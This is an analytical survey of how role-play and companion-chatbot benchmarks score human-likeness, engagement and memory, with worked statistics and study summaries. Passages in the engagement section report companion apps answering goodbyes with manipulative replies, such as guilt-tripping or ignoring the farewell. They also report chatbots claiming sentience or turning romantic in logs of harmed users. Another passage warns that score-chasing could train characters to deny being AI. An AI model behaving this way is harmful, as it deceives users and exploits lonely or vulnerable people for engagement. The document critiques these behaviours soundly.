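MiniMax, the company behind the companion app Talkie, published Role-Play Bench in 2026. The benchmark has no separate user model, so the tested model plays both the character and the user for 100 turns. These conversations are far longer than those in the other benchmarks here. MiniMax sampled 100 character settings in Chinese and 100 in English from an internal library of more than a million prompts, and ran each setting three times, which gives 300 conversations per language.

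A judge model then looks for errors in the character's lines. MiniMax argues that people disagree about the best reply but find it much easier to agree on what is wrong. Its example is a character who is cold on the outside and fond underneath. Asked "Do you like me?", such a character could flush and deny it or say that the user is annoying, and both replies are fine. The errors fall into three groups:

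| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| Worlds | Mixed languages, repetition and broken formatting; confusion about who is who; breaches of the setting's physical or magical laws |
| Stories | Repeated phrases and plot turns, stagnation, filler; incoherent plot; breaks in character |
| User preferences | Speaking for the user; ignoring the user; leaving nothing to reply to; misjudging the balance between safety and emotional interaction |

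The argument is plausible, but people don't always agree on what counts as an error. Meena's raters often disagreed even on whether a reply made sense. Counting errors also can't separate an acceptable reply from an excellent one. Dorota's "Cheesecake, kid" and her poppy seed reply are both free of errors, but the poppy seed reply is funnier and shows that she remembers the allergy. The Stories group partly corrects for this by penalising filler and stagnation, so a character that stays dull for 100 turns loses points.

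MiniMax's own model, MiniMax-M2-her, ranks first overall but fifth on Stories, so a developer who cares most about plot should probably look first at the four models ranked above it there. The overall win is also weaker evidence because MiniMax drew the settings for both the test and the model's training data from its internal prompt library. It generated the training conversations by having models play both sides. MiniMax doesn't say whether it kept the 100 test settings out of training, but even if it did, the training data was similar to the test.

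MiniMax says that the score "correlates closely with online performance", or how models do with real users of its app. The company has the data to know this, and a reason to want a test that works, since its live trials often took a week or more. But the post gives no figure for the correlation, so outsiders can't tell whether "closely" means 0.9 or 0.5.

Conversation length may be the most useful part of the design. MiniMax reports that most models get worse after about turn 20. RMTBench's longest conversations stop at about that point, and CharacterBench's contexts average about 11 turns, so neither would show much of the decline.

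### How the set-up affects the score

Each design puts words into the conversation that the tested model may not have chosen:

| Benchmark | Who writes the user's messages | Who writes the character's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | A novelist or scriptwriter | The same writer |
| CharacterBench | People or models, then a targeted question | People, fiction writers or other models |
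| RMTBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in advance | The tested model |
| DMT-RoleBench | A strong model, live | The tested model |
| Role-Play Bench | The tested model, live | The tested model |

Yuan and colleagues object that the tested model does not write the earlier replies in CharacterEval, so they argue that the test mostly measures mimicry. A model that would lose Dorota's voice by the fourth turn is given several turns written perfectly in her voice and has to write only one more. This probably inflates weak models' scores and narrows the gaps between them. Fixed contexts do make it easy to compare models fairly, and they are well suited to narrow questions, such as which model best uses a fact from ten turns back. But they are a poor guide to how a whole evening with the character would go.

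RMTBench is in between, with fixed user messages and the model's own replies. This works poorly when the character takes the lead. If Dorota asks "What did your sister ever do to you?", the next scripted message doesn't answer her. A model that asks good questions therefore gains nothing from them, and its conversations may even look less coherent than those of a model that only responds.

A live simulated user fixes that but may not behave like a person. It answers every question, stays on topic and keeps going until the program stops it, whereas a real user might type "lol", change the subject, or get bored and close the app. Leaving matters most for engagement, because a simulated user that never leaves can't show that a character is boring. Developers could check how much these differences matter by having people talk to a few of the same models and seeing whether the models rank in the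 same order.

When the tested model also plays the user, its skill as a user affects its score as a character. Suppose model A makes 10 errors per conversation as the character when A also plays the user, and model B makes 12 with that same user. When B plays its own user, it writes such flat messages that the character runs out of things to say and makes 18 errors. Self-play reports 10 against 18:

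18 − 10 = (12 − 10) + (18 − 12) = 2 + 6

Only 2 of the 8 errors between them come from B playing the character worse. The other 6 come from B playing the user badly, which customers will never see. The bias could also favour a weak model, because its messages as the user might be so undemanding that its character never has to remember anything and so makes few mistakes.

One fix is to use the same user model for every character model, though this may favour characters that happen to suit that user. Testing every character model with every user model would separate the effects of the two, but ten models would then need 100 pairings instead of 10. At Role-Play Bench's 300 conversations per language, that is 30,000 conversations of 100 turns in each language. A smaller test would run every character model with two or three user models and check whether the ranking changes.

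## Scoring human-likeness

CharacterEval, CharacterBench and CoSER all score human-likeness, but their makers mean different things by it.

Tu and colleagues define human-likeness as not sounding "machine-like", since users will resist a character that does. Developers designed most language models to supply information, so the models tend to give robotic, emotionless answers. Zhou and colleagues define human-likeness as the naturalness of a single reply. CoSER, a benchmark in which models act out scenes with characters from novels, calls it *anthropomorphism*. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reuse the CoSER scale in *MEMROLE* to test a method for teaching characters to reason from their memories. A judge model reads a whole conversation and scores it from 0 to 100, considering self-identity, emotional depth, persona coherence and social interaction.

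Dorota's "Dunno, kid. Long night" should score well under the first two definitions because it is natural and doesn't sound like an assistant. Her score under CoSER's definition would depend on whether she opened up later in the conversation.

### From mechanical to in character

CharacterBench's raters use a five-point scale. The answers below are invented replies from Dorota to "Busy tonight?"

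| Grade | What the reply is like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ungrammatical, or does not follow from the conversation | "Busy is bread of the tonight." |
| 2 | Coherent but mechanical, like an encyclopaedia entry, a slogan or a list | "Demand at railway kiosks depends on several factors." |
| 3 | A person could have written it, but nothing in it belongs to this character | "Yeah, pretty busy. How are you?" |
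| 4 | The words fit the character, but gestures and expressions do not clearly do so | "Two trains late, kid. Everybody wants a roll." |
| 5 | Words and gestures both fit the character | "(wiping flour off her hands) Two trains late, kid. Everybody wants a roll." |

The last point depends on describing a gesture or expression. People rarely do this when they text each other, so a score of 5 reflects the conventions of written role-play more than natural conversation.

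CharacterBench's examples show how a rater applies the scale. In one reply that earned a 5, a greedy village head, accused by a villager of squeezing money out of people, frowns and asks whether he is supposed to fix the road for free. A reply from a Song dynasty palace guard earned a 2. When the user asks what he mostly talks about with the royal family, he says state affairs and palace security. The answer is stiff, but his profile describes a formal man who conveys only necessary information, so he may have lost marks for staying in character.

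### The same systems in two benchmarks

Five closed systems, which outsiders can use only through their makers' services, appear in both CharacterEval and CharacterBench. Their scores for human-likeness in Chinese are:

| System | CharacterEval | Rank | CharacterBench | Rank | Difference in rank, *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-NPC | 3.836 | 1 | 2.93 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| MiniMax | 3.768 | 2 | 3.02 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
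| CharacterGLM | 3.738 | 3 | 2.87 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 3.143 | 4 | 3.21 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.565 | 5 | 3.32 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The *rank correlation* is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* systems it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 34) / (5 × 24) = −0.7

So the two benchmarks rank the systems in nearly opposite orders. With only five systems, though, two random orderings would have a correlation of −0.7 or lower about 12% of the time. Both benchmarks also tested one open model, Baichuan2-13B, which scored 3.700 in CharacterEval and 2.21 in CharacterBench. Including it weakens the correlation to about −0.5.

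Some of the gaps are also too small to interpret. Each CharacterBench score rests on 250 replies, so if grades have a standard deviation of about one point, two models need to differ by about 0.18 for the gap to reach twice its standard error. The three role-play models are within 0.15 of each other, and so are the two GPT models. But the GPT models are at the bottom in one benchmark and at the top in the other, which does need explaining.

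GPT-3.5 is the easier case to explain. In CharacterEval it often said that it was only an AI assistant, which sounds machine-like. CharacterBench's prompt told the general-purpose models to use colloquial language, express emotions naturally and keep each reply within 15 Chinese characters, which leaves little room for a disclaimer or a lecture. CharacterEval used one prompt for every model, with minor adjustments for the closed ones. The versions may also differ, since CharacterEval used the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 and CharacterBench used the November 2023 release of GPT-4. Without GPT-3.5, the correlation among the remaining four systems in the table is −0.4.

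The choice of judge may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Both benchmarks use trained judge models, whose human-likeness grades correlate with people's at only about 0.5. Tu and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the CharacterEval replies, and its human-likeness scores were 4.80 for GPT-4, 4.74 for MiniMax, 4.58 for Baichuan-NPC, 4.43 for CharacterGLM and 3.71 for GPT-3.5. Without GPT-3.5, this order matches CharacterBench exactly. GPT-4 may have favoured its own replies, but that wouldn't explain the order of the other three. Baichuan2-13B is an exception, because GPT-4 gave it 4.73, just behind MiniMax, but it came last of the six in CharacterBench. The judge that Tu and colleagues trained may also be biased, because they built it on a Baichuan model and Baichuan's system came first in its scores.

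The benchmarks' different definitions of human-likeness do not fully explain why their rankings differ. Only CharacterBench explicitly requires a fitting gesture for top marks, so models that write poor gestures should rank lower there than in CharacterEval. CharacterGLM fits this pattern. Its bracketed actions scored 2.30 in CharacterEval, the second lowest of fifteen models, and it fell from third to fifth. But Baichuan-NPC had the best actions, at 2.91, and fell from first to fourth, while GPT-3.5 had the worst and rose to first.

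The dialogue contexts may matter more. CharacterEval's scenes come from Chinese fiction, and Tu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's mostly English training hurts its performance on them. CharacterBench tests human-likeness with ordinary user messages from a wider mix of conversations.

The little direct evidence from human graders supports CharacterEval's order. People grading the replies collected for CharacterBench gave the lowest human-likeness grade to 2% of Baichuan-NPC's replies, 6% of CharacterGLM's, 8% of MiniMax's and 11% of GPT-4's. They did not grade GPT-3.5. This is only weak evidence, because the lowest grade marks incoherent replies and GPT-4 could still have the best average. Human graders in CharacterGLM's own test also rated it above GPT-4 for human-likeness.

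The same people could grade the same replies on both scales. If the two rankings still differed, the definitions would be the cause.

### Human writers as a baseline

Neither benchmark's results include a score for human writers, so it is hard to tell how close 3.8 out of 5 is to human level. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) compares LLM and human responses directly.

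The researchers used a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication-training software. In it, a customer haggles with a supplier over a contract renewal, and human writers had scripted the supplier's 23 replies. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on 90 other scenarios and had it write its own version of each reply. Each of 38 people saw 11 or 12 of the turns, picked the reply that fitted the conversation best, and then rated both replies on six qualities, including naturalness on a scale from 1 to 3.

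Fewer than half of the participants chose the model's reply in 20 of the 23 turns. The naturalness ratings also drifted apart. In the statistical model that Lu and colleagues fitted, the human replies gained 0.016 points per turn, while the model's replies changed by

0.016 − 0.021 = −0.005 points per turn

The model's lead over the human script at turn *t* is 0.102 − 0.021*t*. The lead starts at about 0.08, which is not statistically significant, and disappears by about turn 5. By turn 23 the model is 0.38 behind on a two-point scale.

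The coefficients reported by Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's naturalness barely changes while the human script's improves, which is milder than the sharp degradation they describe. Overall quality follows the same pattern, with the human replies gaining 0.027 per turn and the model's losing 0.002, so the model would have looked steady without the human replies for comparison.

The set-up gives the human replies some advantage, because the customer's lines come from the same script. At turn 12, the human supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks, while the model's supplier refuses any discount. The customer's next line shows that they appreciate the suggestion, which makes sense only after the human reply. Only 5% of participants preferred the model's reply at this turn. However, the model could see the customer's next line before writing, so it could have written a reply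 that fit.

The preferences may also reflect things other than naturalness. The model's best result, 68%, came at turn 19, where its supplier was willing to lower the price increase to 15% and the human one stayed at 16%. Although the gap between the ratings widened over the turns, the preferences showed no significant trend.

As a check on whether the results held elsewhere, a judge model rated three more scenarios. The gap widened there too, but the change fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). These results are all for one small model from 2024, and current models might do much better.

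The original author has already written the next line of every scene, so CharacterEval could add a human baseline just by having raters grade that line along with the models' replies.

### Whether more human-like is better

Tu and colleagues' claim that users resist machine-like characters is plausible, but they didn't test it on users. In the negotiation study, ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.66 with how interesting a reply was, 0.57 with how well it fitted the context and 0.50 with naturalness. Naturalness seems to help, but it isn't the main thing people respond to. See and colleagues' chatbots, which were enjoyable but not very human, also support this.

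A high human-likeness score is also a poor guide to whether a model is playing its character faithfully. On Li and colleagues' test, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-2.0-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on anthropomorphism, at 63.35 and 63.11, but they scored 43.97 and 69.84 on fidelity to the character.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.98 on anthropomorphism, less than three points above CharacterGLM-6B, a far smaller and older model, but led it by 28 points on storyline quality. Either human-likeness has little to do with general ability, or the judge scores it by unusual criteria.

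The score also depends on the character being played. For *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 character profiles, about half of them immoral, and tested five models on CoSER-style scenes with three characters each. Scenes with two or three immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than the others on the average of anthropomorphism, character fidelity and storyline quality.

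They also compared two stages of a model's training, before and after direct preference optimisation. The anthropomorphism scores were:

| Stage | Mostly moral characters | Mostly immoral characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.78 | 6.02 | 4.76 |
| After preference training | 13.53 | 6.32 | 7.21 |

Preference training made decent characters noticeably more human-like but barely improved villains. The judge, GPT-4o, might rate cruel characters as less human, but Jun and colleagues report that human raters found the same overall pattern, so the models probably cause at least part of the gap. A benchmark with many villains will therefore tend to give the same model a lower human-likeness score than one with mostly decent characters.

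These scores are also far below the 40 to 63 that Li and colleagues report with the same rubric but a different judge, different models and different scenes, so the numbers are meaningful only within one set-up.

### Convincing characters and hidden machines

A user who picks Dorota from a menu of characters knows that she is fictional and wants her to be convincing. If the user asks how the rye bread turned out and she replies that she is an AI assistant, that ruins the scene and a low grade is fair.

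If a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person, the character should say it is an AI, but that answer would probably still get a 2 on CharacterBench's scale for sounding mechanical. An in-character denial such as "(snorts) Thirty years at this kiosk, kid, of course I'm real" could get a 5. Developers who train on the scores, as Zhou and colleagues did, could end up teaching their characters to lie about being machines.

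Li and colleagues warn that better role-play can make deceptive impersonation and emotional manipulation easier, and they call for clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. A permanent label beside the chat window can provide this disclosure while Dorota stays in character and goes on complaining about doctors. The label may not be enough for someone who has begun to doubt it, so the model also needs to answer honestly when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI.

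Benchmark makers could leave questions about whether the user is talking to a person out of the human-likeness score and mark the answers separately as pass or fail. However, sincere questions can be hard to tell from playful ones. "Are you even real?" is probably part of the game after a joke about burnt rolls, but a lonely user may ask it sincerely. Test messages can avoid this ambiguity with explicit wording, such as "Stop the role-play for a second. Am I talking to a person?"

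## Scoring engagement

Engagement can mean a third party's rating of a reply, the user's own report of a conversation, or the user's behaviour, such as how many messages they send, how long they stay and whether they come back. CharacterBench uses third-party ratings, while companies mostly track behaviour.

Suppose two users chat with Dorota on the same night. One asks about Sunday's cake, laughs at the reply about poppy seeds and goes to bed. The other can't sleep, keeps chatting until two in the morning and wishes they had stopped at midnight.

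| Measure | Cake user | Sleepless user |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's grade for Dorota's last reply (1 to 5) | 5 | 3 |
| User's own rating of the chat (0 to 100) | 85 | 40 |
| Time in the app | 6 minutes | 150 minutes |

The cake user had the better evening, but a company that counts minutes would want more nights like the sleepless user's.

### Outsiders' grades and users' own reports

Zhou and colleagues' engagement dimension covers the user's interest and emotional connection, but two annotators, rather than the user, grade it. Each reads the profile, a context of about ten turns and one reply, and grades the reply from 1 to 5. If they disagree, a third annotator joins them and they discuss the reply until they agree. Some of the contexts come from fiction or from conversations between two language models, so they have no real user whose interest could be graded.

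The annotators are therefore guessing how someone else would feel. People can be good at this, but an annotator who reads only one reply won't experience how tiresome a repeated word like "kid" becomes over a long conversation. Two annotators who agree may also just be making the same guess.

GPT-3.5 ranked first of the eighteen models on engagement in Chinese, with 3.54, while MiniMax's role-play model ranked tenth, with 3.15. MiniMax runs companion apps with real users, but these grades don't show whether those users would stay longer with GPT-3.5.

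Researchers can ask users how engaging they found an AI instead of inferring it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked participants after each conversation to rate how engaging and how likeable they found the AI, on scales from 0 to 100. Each rating covers the whole conversation and comes from the person who had it. This method is expensive because people must have new conversations with every new model.

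Even users' reports can measure different things. The questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks whether users spend more time with their companion than they intended, feel a growing urge to use it, or need more of it to get the same pleasure. A user might agree with all of these and still give a chat a low rating. Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to seek it out "wanting". The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as happens in addiction.

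### What MiniMax sees in its apps

Platforms can easily record the behaviour of millions of users, but those records don't show why users behave as they do. MiniMax has published observations from three years of running Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye. The company is describing its own product and its post gives almost no figures, so the observations are better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

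The number of conversation turns drops significantly after turn 20. MiniMax takes this to mean that novelty drives shallow role-play and that users stay long-term only if they form a stable emotional connection with the character. But most models also drop in quality on Role-Play Bench at about the same point, so users may be leaving because the character has started repeating itself. The two explanations call for different fixes, and an experiment could separate them by giving some users a model that keeps its quality for longer.

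The company also found that session duration predicts satisfaction well and that turn count is a weaker predictor. This is plausible, because a conversation with one-line replies can reach many turns in a few minutes, while a user absorbed in a long scene may send only a handful of messages. However, the company doesn't explain in its post how it measured satisfaction. Duration is also flawed, since it can include time when the user has put the phone down.

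Users press the "regenerate" button, which asks for a different version of a reply, mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love. MiniMax thinks these users are trying to get an important moment exactly right, which suggests that they care about the scene. The same press could also be a complaint, and a simple count might treat every press as one. If this observation holds, replies at turning points deserve more weight than the rest, but CharacterBench scores engagement on ordinary next messages.

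Averages can also hide which users are engaged. The company reports that even niche characters keep loyal users, who come for the characters' quirks. A model that made every character a little more agreeable might raise the average grade and drive those users away.

Until mid-2024 MiniMax judged new models mainly by A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare what they do. The tests were slow, and they had trouble with long-term users, who had got used to how their character talked. An otherwise better model could feel to them like a different person. Users' behaviour in the first week after a change may therefore reflect the shock of the change as well as the quality of the model.

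### Meta's attempt to predict engagement

A benchmark would be much more useful if its engagement score predicted the result of an A/B test. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tried to build such a score at Meta. Their product is a general assistant and not a role-play character, so the method is more relevant here than the numbers. It works as follows:

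1. The researchers label logged sessions by whether the user started a new session within six hours.
2. They train a classifier, a language model with a yes-or-no output, to predict that label from the conversation and the assistant's reply.
3. Each new version of the assistant answers 4,832 stored prompts. The classifier scores the answers, and the researchers compare the average with the current version's.
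4. A calibration map turns the difference into a predicted change in engagement in a live test.

The map is a weighted sum:

predicted change = *d* × (*β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂ + *β*₃*z*₃ + *β*₄*z*₄)

Each *z* is something the researchers know before launch, such as the difference in classifier scores, and *d* adjusts for the length of the test. One *z* records whether the new version's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The researchers fitted the weights *β* to past experiments, froze them and applied the map to 113 later comparisons between a new version and a control, taken from eight A/B tests.

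For each comparison, the score predicts a rise or a fall, or gives no prediction if the evidence is too uncertain. The A/B test then shows a clear rise, a clear fall or no clear change over seven days.

| | Raw classifier | With calibration map |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| A/B test showed no clear change | 17 | 17 |
| Precision | 33.3% | 77.3% |
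| Recall | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

*Precision* is the share of calls that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the 68 clear changes that the score caught. *F1* combines them and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × correct / (calls + clear changes) = (2 × 58) / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

F1 penalizes false alarms and reversed predictions equally, although a false alarm wastes a test and a reversed prediction can make a team drop the better version. Li and colleagues therefore count reversed predictions separately.

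The improvement comes mostly from the tier term. In the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers, the raw classifier made 32 calls and got 31 backwards, while the map got 33 calls right. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, the map's F1 was 66.7% against the classifier's 63.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The team most needs help with comparisons within a tier, because it wants to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts.

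In an earlier batch of tests, the classifier predicted higher engagement in all 22 comparisons between tiers, but engagement fell in every one. Li and colleagues made each prediction before its test ran, but they decided to split the results by tier after seeing the outcomes. The split explains the failure well, but this explanation still needs a test planned in advance.

Meta's teams had five other offline evaluators, a mix of judge models and rule-based checkers. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, their F1 ranged from 0% to 46.7%, compared with 72.4% for the calibrated score. The evaluators may not have been designed to predict engagement, but neither are most grades for reply quality.

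### What this means for a benchmark's rating

Li and colleagues describe three "alignments" that such a prediction depends on. The training label has to represent the outcome that matters, the classifier has to respond to real differences between assistants, and the test prompts and averaging have to preserve those differences. A better classifier or more prompts can't fix a problem with the label. Their evidence tests all three together and doesn't validate the label or the classifier separately.

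CharacterBench's engagement score has three weaknesses. Its labels are annotators' grades, which CharacterBench doesn't test against how long users stay or how much they enjoy themselves. Its judge model's engagement grades correlate with human ones at 0.58 in Chinese and 0.53 in English, so the score is a noisy estimate even of the annotators' grades. Each test case is also a single reply, though interest builds or fades over a conversation.

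Meta's team also found that, on 130 comparisons, adding three turns with a simulated user before scoring raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but extending this to eight turns lowered it to 76.2%. The researchers chose the best length using the same comparisons, and on a larger set the gain from three turns was too uncertain to rely on. The result is still a reason to try scoring engagement over several replies.

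Developers could audit a role-play benchmark the same way, by publishing engagement scores for several models, randomly assigning real users to those models, and counting how often the scores predicted which of two models people enjoyed more or returned to. Without such an audit, a score of 3.5 means only that annotators, or a model trained to imitate them, rated the replies fairly engaging.

### When engagement is bad for the user

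Predicting return visits perfectly wouldn't show whether the visits were good for anyone. Li and colleagues point out that their six-hour label is the same whether a user returns because the assistant helped or because it didn't. They don't use the score to measure welfare or to decide what to launch.

Companion apps can raise engagement more directly by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used GPT to play a person chatting on companion apps, including Character.AI and Talkie. GPT said goodbye after four replies, and the researchers collected 1,200 answers to the goodbyes, 200 per app. They sorted the manipulative answers into six types, which included implying that the user was hurting the character by leaving, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if there had been no goodbye.

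Dorota could charmingly try to keep a user from leaving: "Going already, kid? And who keeps me company till the first train?" An annotator might well give that reply a 5, and it would probably lengthen the session. It would also pass Role-Play Bench's check that a character leaves the user something to reply to. But a good reply to a goodbye often leaves nothing to answer. "Night, kid. Mind the ice" is less engaging by most measures, but better for a user who has work in the morning.

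Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use, by their own or their families' account, had caused psychological harm. One of the 19 died by suicide. A language model labelled each message for features such as romantic interest, and the researchers then estimated how many more messages followed those with each feature, adjusting for how far into the conversation they came.

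After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. A developer who judged engagement only by conversation length might conclude that characters should declare love and claim to be sentient.

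These are correlations, and the cause could run either way. Romance may keep people talking, or people who already plan to talk for a long time may be more likely to turn romantic. Because all the participants had reported harm, the logs can't be used to estimate how often romantic conversations go well. Most of the messages came from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, not from a companion app.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI itself. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those with higher use at follow-up reported lower well-being, even after the researchers allowed for well-being at the start. Lower in-person contact statistically explained much of the link. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use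 went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 more well-being:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The path through in-person contact accounts for about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is tiny for any one person. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Seeing fewer friends may lead people to use Character.AI, rather than the reverse. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants dropped out, and heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this as far as their data allowed.

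Random assignment helps separate the effects of chatbot use from the reasons people choose to use chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the Replika group (22%) said they had continued, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group (62%).

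That is good evidence that Replika was less habit-forming than word games for people who had not chosen it themselves. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, who might get attached much faster, and Wordle is a demanding comparison because so many people play it daily. The study detected no effect on loneliness, but with about 77 people in each group it would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so it can't rule out effects as small as those in the Character.AI survey.

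Kirk and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 3,534 people in all, in which they changed the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warmer, funnier and readier to talk about its own feelings and supposed experiences. Most companion characters are designed to do all of this. One group of 2,028 people talked to its version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

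In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. Their ratings of the warm versions then fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so that by the twentieth session the lead was

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4

Over the same weeks, participants grew sadder about their conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so it may overstate how an ordinary user would feel. But participants were assigned their versions at random, so the warmth caused the difference between the groups. Warmth made the AI more appealing at first and people more attached to it, but four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

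Engagement ratings peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and fell beyond it, so the warmest version wasn't the most engaging. A benchmark that grades a single reply resembles the first session much more than the twentieth, so it will tend to overrate warm characters. To correct for this, its makers would need the same people to rate the same character again after several weeks.

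## Scoring memory and consistency

"Memory" in role-play covers at least five abilities, and a model can have one without the others. Dorota could fail at each of them:

| Kind of memory | How Dorota gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact from the conversation | She said her nephew fixed the oven, and now she credits a repairman |
| Not contradicting herself | She says she has never left Poland, then describes a summer in Copenhagen |
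| Staying true to the profile | She tells the user to trust whatever the doctor says |
| Knowing only what she knows at that point in the story | In chapter 3 of a novel about her, she mentions a fire that breaks out in chapter 9 |
| Acting on what was agreed without reciting it | The user asked her not to bring up their divorce, and she asks how the ex-husband is |

Together, CharacterBench and CharacterEval test the first three. CharacterBench's boundary consistency tests whether a character stays within its own world, but not whether it stays at the right point in the story. Neither benchmark tests whether a character acts on what was agreed.

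### Direct questions

Zhou and colleagues test memory with a question about something the character said earlier, and annotators grade the answer on a four-point scale. If Dorota had said that her nephew Marek fixed the oven and the user asks who fixed it, the grades would go roughly like this:

| Grade | What the reply is like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradicts the conversation | "Some repairman, kid." |
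| 2 | Does not answer the question | "Don't get me started on that oven." |
| 3 | Correct but incomplete | "Somebody in the family." |
| 4 | Correct and complete | "Marek, my nephew." |

An evasive answer scores higher than a wrong one, which makes sense because it tells the user nothing false. But the description of a score of 3 also mentions wording that differs from the original, so a strict rater could mark Dorota down for saying "my sister's boy".

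Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SocialBench*, did without raters. Most of their benchmark is multiple choice, but for memory the model writes its own answer. The user asks a question, the conversation moves on to other things, and the user asks the same question again. A program then checks the new answer for keywords from the old one:

coverage = keywords repeated / keywords expected

If Dorota first says she worked in Gdańsk, Gdynia and Sopot, and later mentions only Gdańsk and Sopot, she scores 2/3. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it is crude because "I never worked in Sopot" would earn credit for Sopot.

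The short-term questions reach back up to 40 messages and the long-term ones further. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| Baichuan-2-Turbo | 80.1 | 78.9 |
| CharGLM-3 (role-play model) | 81.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Baichuan-NPC-Turbo (role-play model) | 76.5 | 22.4 |

Chen and colleagues think role-play models do worse than general-purpose models from the same families because they are worse at following instructions. That doesn't explain the result for Baichuan-NPC-Turbo, which followed the same kind of instruction well in short conversations. It may have been unable to read the long conversations in full. These average about 77 messages of 41 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 3,200 tokens, and a model with a small input limit would lose the start of many of them. Chen and colleagues list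 this model's limit as unknown.

The format of the test also affects scores. MiniMax's abab5.5s scored only 29.6% on the short-term questions, less than half of GPT-4-Turbo's score. On CharacterBench's four-point questions, converted to a five-point scale, it scored 3.76 in Chinese, close behind GPT-4's 3.97.

### Using a memory without being asked

*We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemReal-Bench, which compares how characters handle direct questions about a remembered fact, such as "What is my sister allergic to?", with how they handle situated probes, which make the fact relevant without asking for it, as when a user mentions Sunday's cake. Jia, Wu and colleagues distilled users' personalities, habits and relationships from a month of conversations between real users and characters, then used these to generate new conversations, some with one character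 and some with a group. They left the raw logs out of the benchmark for privacy. The benchmark has 4,617 turns, 511 direct questions about them and 310 situated probes.

A situated probe is an ordinary message that should remind the system of something the user said earlier, without mentioning it. In the example that opens the paper, a user once said that they prefer to be alone when upset, and more recently said they were nervous about an interview. Today they say they feel low. A system that searches for similar past messages finds the old remark about solitude and leaves the user alone, whereas a good companion gently asks about the interview.

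A judge model marks each reply as a pass or a fail. To pass, the reply must contain a detail, choice or action that depends on the history and that nobody could have guessed from the user's message alone. A reply that offers only general sympathy fails, but a reply can pass without reciting past events.

Jia and colleagues first gave the model the exact memories that each question or probe called for, so it had nothing to search for. It answered 96.7% of the direct questions. On the situated probes it did much worse:

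| Dimension | What the reply should do | Probes | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual realisation | Use a past event to shape the reply or change a plan | 143 | 53.9% |
| World consistency | Respect the rules of the story's world | 33 | 63.6% |
| Relational realisation | Keep to the closeness, distance and promises in the history | 47 | 42.6% |
| Role realisation | Act on the character's established principles and habits | 52 | 61.5% |
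| Personalisation | Suit the user's known preferences | 35 | 20.0% |
| All | | 310 | 50.6% |

The direct questions cover only the first two dimensions, so the fairest comparison leaves out the other three. On the 176 probes for the first two, the model passed 55.7%, still 41 points below its score on the direct questions. Personalisation was hardest, probably because a user has many preferences and the model has to work out which one currently applies.

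In practice nobody hands the model the right memories. A memory system, which is software that stores past conversations and picks out pieces for the model to read, has to find them. Jia and colleagues compared four such systems, including their own, MindMem:

| What the model receives | Direct questions | Situated probes |
|---|---|---|
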